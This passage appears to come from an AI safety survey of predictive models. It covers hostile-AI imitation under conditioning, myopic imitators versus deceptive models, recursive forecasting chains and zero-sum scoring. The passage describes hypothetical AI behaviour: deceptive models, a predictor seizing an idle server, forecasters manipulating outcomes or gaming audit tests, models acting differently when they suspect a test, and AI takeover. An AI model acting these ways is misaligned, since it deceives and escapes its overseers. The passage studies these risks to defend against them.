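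A language model also has to infer from its prompt whom to imitate, and it can infer wrongly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a prompt that asks for research so good that humans are unlikely to have produced it. The model may infer that a hostile AI wrote the research, and then predict what that AI would write.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to such an AI already existing and being able to fake whatever the prompt describes, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to humans producing the research in the time available. If the prompt implies that the research exists, then by the model's estimate the AI is ten times as likely as humans to have written it.

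Amplification makes this worse. If users feed each answer into the next prompt, the prompt may describe a year of research that appeared overnight, which looks even less like human work. Training on the results also teaches the model that AI systems write such text. Users could run many separate simulations instead, but if each has an independent probability p of imitating a hostile AI, they should expect one such answer in about 1/p runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is therefore pessimistic about using amplification with predictive models, although amplification is meant to approximate HCH.

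The approach also limits what users can safely request to roughly what some group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years. Asking for more practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI's output. The hope was that work within this limit would be enough to help align the next, more capable models.

### Whether the simulation can be efficient

Hubinger sees efficiency as LCDT's main advantage, because the agent can work to run a simulation well without having a motive to tamper with it. One obstacle is Collman's concern that simulated people may themselves count as agents. Collman also questioned whether the simulation would be easy to understand, since an LCDT agent could be little more than a wrapper around an opaque function that outputs HCH's answers. Shimi still expected some benefit, because developers would at least know which part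 of the causal model represented the human.

An imitator that reasons in writing may also have to split a question into parts as a person would, and those parts may suit human strengths rather than its own. Users could ask it to imitate a person dividing up work for an AI, but that would give it more reason to think that AIs are involved.

Any good predictor needs to plan its own computing to some extent, since it can't simulate the whole world in detail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that such a predictor might search for a program to solve some subproblem and end up running one with harmful aims. An agent with good goals would want to avoid this, but a system whose only goal is prediction has no reason to. The predictor might even come to treat the outside world as part of its computing resources. LCDT alone wouldn't prevent that, because the predictor could take over an idle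 server without influencing anyone's decision.

### Predicting a planner without becoming one

A model that predicts far-sighted people needs some way to plan, which makes it harder to define its myopia. *How complex are myopic imitators* (2022) defines myopia for models that generate several candidate outputs and select among them. A component is a "decision point" if the candidate it selects could become the model's final output. The model is myopic if no decision point directly uses long-term consequences to select a candidate. Components inside the model's representation of a human may use such consequences, because they only supply information about the human.

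This definition works less well for a model that outputs whatever its simulated human would say, because the human's far-sighted choice becomes the model's output. According to the post, the distinction is also less clear when the same internal signals carry both candidates and other information.

Its main question is whether myopic imitators are simpler than deceptive models that would do equally well in training. It assumes the model already understands the world and counts the extra bits needed to specify each algorithm. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds an algorithm, training is about a million times more likely to find one that is 20 bits shorter.

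Myopic imitators usually did best. One of the two leading candidates uses the model's existing knowledge of how a given person would respond, and sometimes loses because it can't exploit flaws in the training signal. The other predicts what would be in the training set, which sometimes generalises terribly. The post states with confidence that the analysis's assumptions don't describe current deep learning, and leaves open whether LCDT is myopic in the same sense. The analysis therefore mainly suggests that myopic imitation needn't be complicated, and doesn't establish that training will produce it.

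*Conditioning Predictive Models* also presents a fairly optimistic case for ordinary pre-training, because predicting the next word is a simple goal to specify. But a model that can predict human planners already contains much of what it would need to plan for itself, and gradient descent might easily repurpose those mechanisms. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely. The safety gain from myopic imitation therefore depends on later training as well as on whom the model imitates.

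### Forecasts that take too long to check

A short-sighted model may also be unwilling to forecast distant events well. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model called Requiem. During training, its developers could check forecasts against events only up to about a month ahead, so they rewarded longer forecasts for looking good at the time. When they ask in August about a November election, Requiem gives impressive reasoning that turns out to be worse than its short-range record would suggest. It could have done better, but it cares mainly about rewards that arrive soon.

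The proposed solution is to break the forecast into a chain of shorter ones:

1. On August 7, the developers ask what the model will forecast on September 7.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7, and score the August answer against the September one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and score the September answer against the October one.
4. On November 7, they score the October answer against the result.

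The argument for honesty works backward from the election. The October model does best by giving its true estimate, so the September model does best by predicting that estimate, and the August model by predicting the September one. Suppose that in August the model expects its later estimate of a candidate's chances to be either 70% or 40%, with equal probability. Its best August answer is 55%, which is its honest estimate. If the August model can predict a mistake in a later forecast, the later model should be able to detect the mistake too and has an incentive to correct it.

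This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that use later estimates to correct earlier ones. The usual update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

For the first link in the chain, s is the situation on August 7, s′ is the situation on September 7, and V is the forecast in each. The reward r between them is 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. If the forecast was 50% in August and 60% in September, a learning rate α of 0.1 moves the August estimate to 51%. Temporal-difference learning normally makes a system better at predicting. Arun mainly wants to use it to give a reason to try to a model that already predicts well, so the method might work even before any training.

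### How errors add up

If the model is simply bad at forecasting elections, the error enters the chain once, at the last forecast. A bias toward optimism can enter at every step, because each forecast adds some optimism to a later forecast that the model already predicts will be optimistic. Arun represents the bias as a bonus proportional to the forecast. The error then grows linearly with the length of the chain under the Brier score and exponentially under log loss.

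The event in the table has a true chance of 1%. The bonuses are invented and sized so that both chains reach about 7% after three forecasts.

| Forecasts in the chain | First forecast under the Brier score | First forecast under log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 21% | 76% |

Developers can reduce this bias by training on the chain, because every step produces an error that training can correct. If they only describe the scheme to the model, nothing corrects the bias, and a long chain under log loss could be badly misleading.

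### When the chain fails

The scheme depends on the final check against events. Without it, the model could give any series of forecasts that agreed with one another, so the developers must still control the reward when the result arrives. If they ask whether AI systems will seize control from humans, the model may predict whatever those systems would reward. Stopping the chain just before the takeover doesn't solve this, because rewards given soon afterward could still influence the last forecast.

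Imperfect measurements cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the developers ask which auditing technique will best catch misaligned models, and plan to judge the answer on test models they built themselves. The forecaster has a reason to name the technique that will do best on those test models, even if it would miss real misalignment. Training another AI system to get favorable forecasts is riskier, since that system could learn to tamper with the measurements.

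The model also has to believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it thinks the arrangement is a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good now. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to models.

Finally, the forecast shouldn't have much effect on the outcome. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their rivals will keep to cautious schedules. It forecasts that most will speed up. Each company decides that it would lose too much by slowing down alone, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true. Arun mentions LCDT as a possible remedy, but thinks it would need changes to work here.

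In Example A, though, a chain would remove part of the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the oracle publishes a forecast p and later gives a second forecast that nobody reads. The developers score the second forecast against the result, so the oracle's best second answer is the true chance, 0.2 + 0.5p. If they score the first by its squared distance from the second, its loss is

(p − 0.2 − 0.5p)² = (0.5p − 0.2)².

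This loss is zero at 0.4, so even a score maximiser announces the fixed point. Comparing two forecasts leaves out the uncertainty term that made 0 attractive under the usual Brier loss, though log loss would keep that term. The improvement also affects only the choice between accurate and inaccurate forecasts. In the bank-run case, all three fixed points would have a loss of zero, so the score would not steer the oracle away from predicting a run. If news might arrive between the two forecasts, a score maximiser would again have a reason to make events more predictable.

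### Making predictors compete

Another approach removes the gain from manipulation without limiting how the model reasons. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision maker who asks a predictor what would happen after each possible action, then takes the action that looks best. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), the first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If the predictor gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict.

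Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson uses at least two predictors and gives each its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the resulting scores add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast.

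Now suppose one of two predictors gives the first action a 20% chance while the other honestly gives 50%. The decision maker believes the honest forecast and takes the first action. The dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 0.92 against its rival's 0.69, so it is about 0.22 behind. If both are dishonest, either can get 0.22 ahead by switching to honesty. Steering the decision maker toward an outcome that is easier to predict doesn't help, because it improves the rival's score just as much.

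Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Forecasts about the other actions may still be inaccurate, because nobody can check them. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

The same kind of scoring helps in both worked examples. In Example B, suppose two models compete on both the subquestion and the human's choice. A model that gives the stock answer still loses 0.20 on the subquestion, but its gain of 0.49 from making the human easier to predict cancels out because the other model gains the same amount. In Example A, suppose donors respond to the average of two forecasts. With zero-sum Brier scores, both forecasters announce 0.4 in the symmetric equilibrium, whereas ordinary scores lead two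 traders to 0.30. The predictors can still consider how people will react, reason in several steps and look years ahead.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, using a training method that deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models with ordinary scores learned to influence it, became less accurate about the actions as a whole and stopped improving the decision maker's results. Zero-sum scoring prevented this and removed the behavior from models that had already learned it. The most effective version used the same model to make two slightly different predictions and had them compete.

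The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, and the simulation is much simpler than any real application. Competition also works only if each predictor treats the others' forecasts as fixed. An evidential reasoner that expects an exact copy to match its forecast will expect a score of zero whatever it forecasts, so the score gives it no reason to be accurate.
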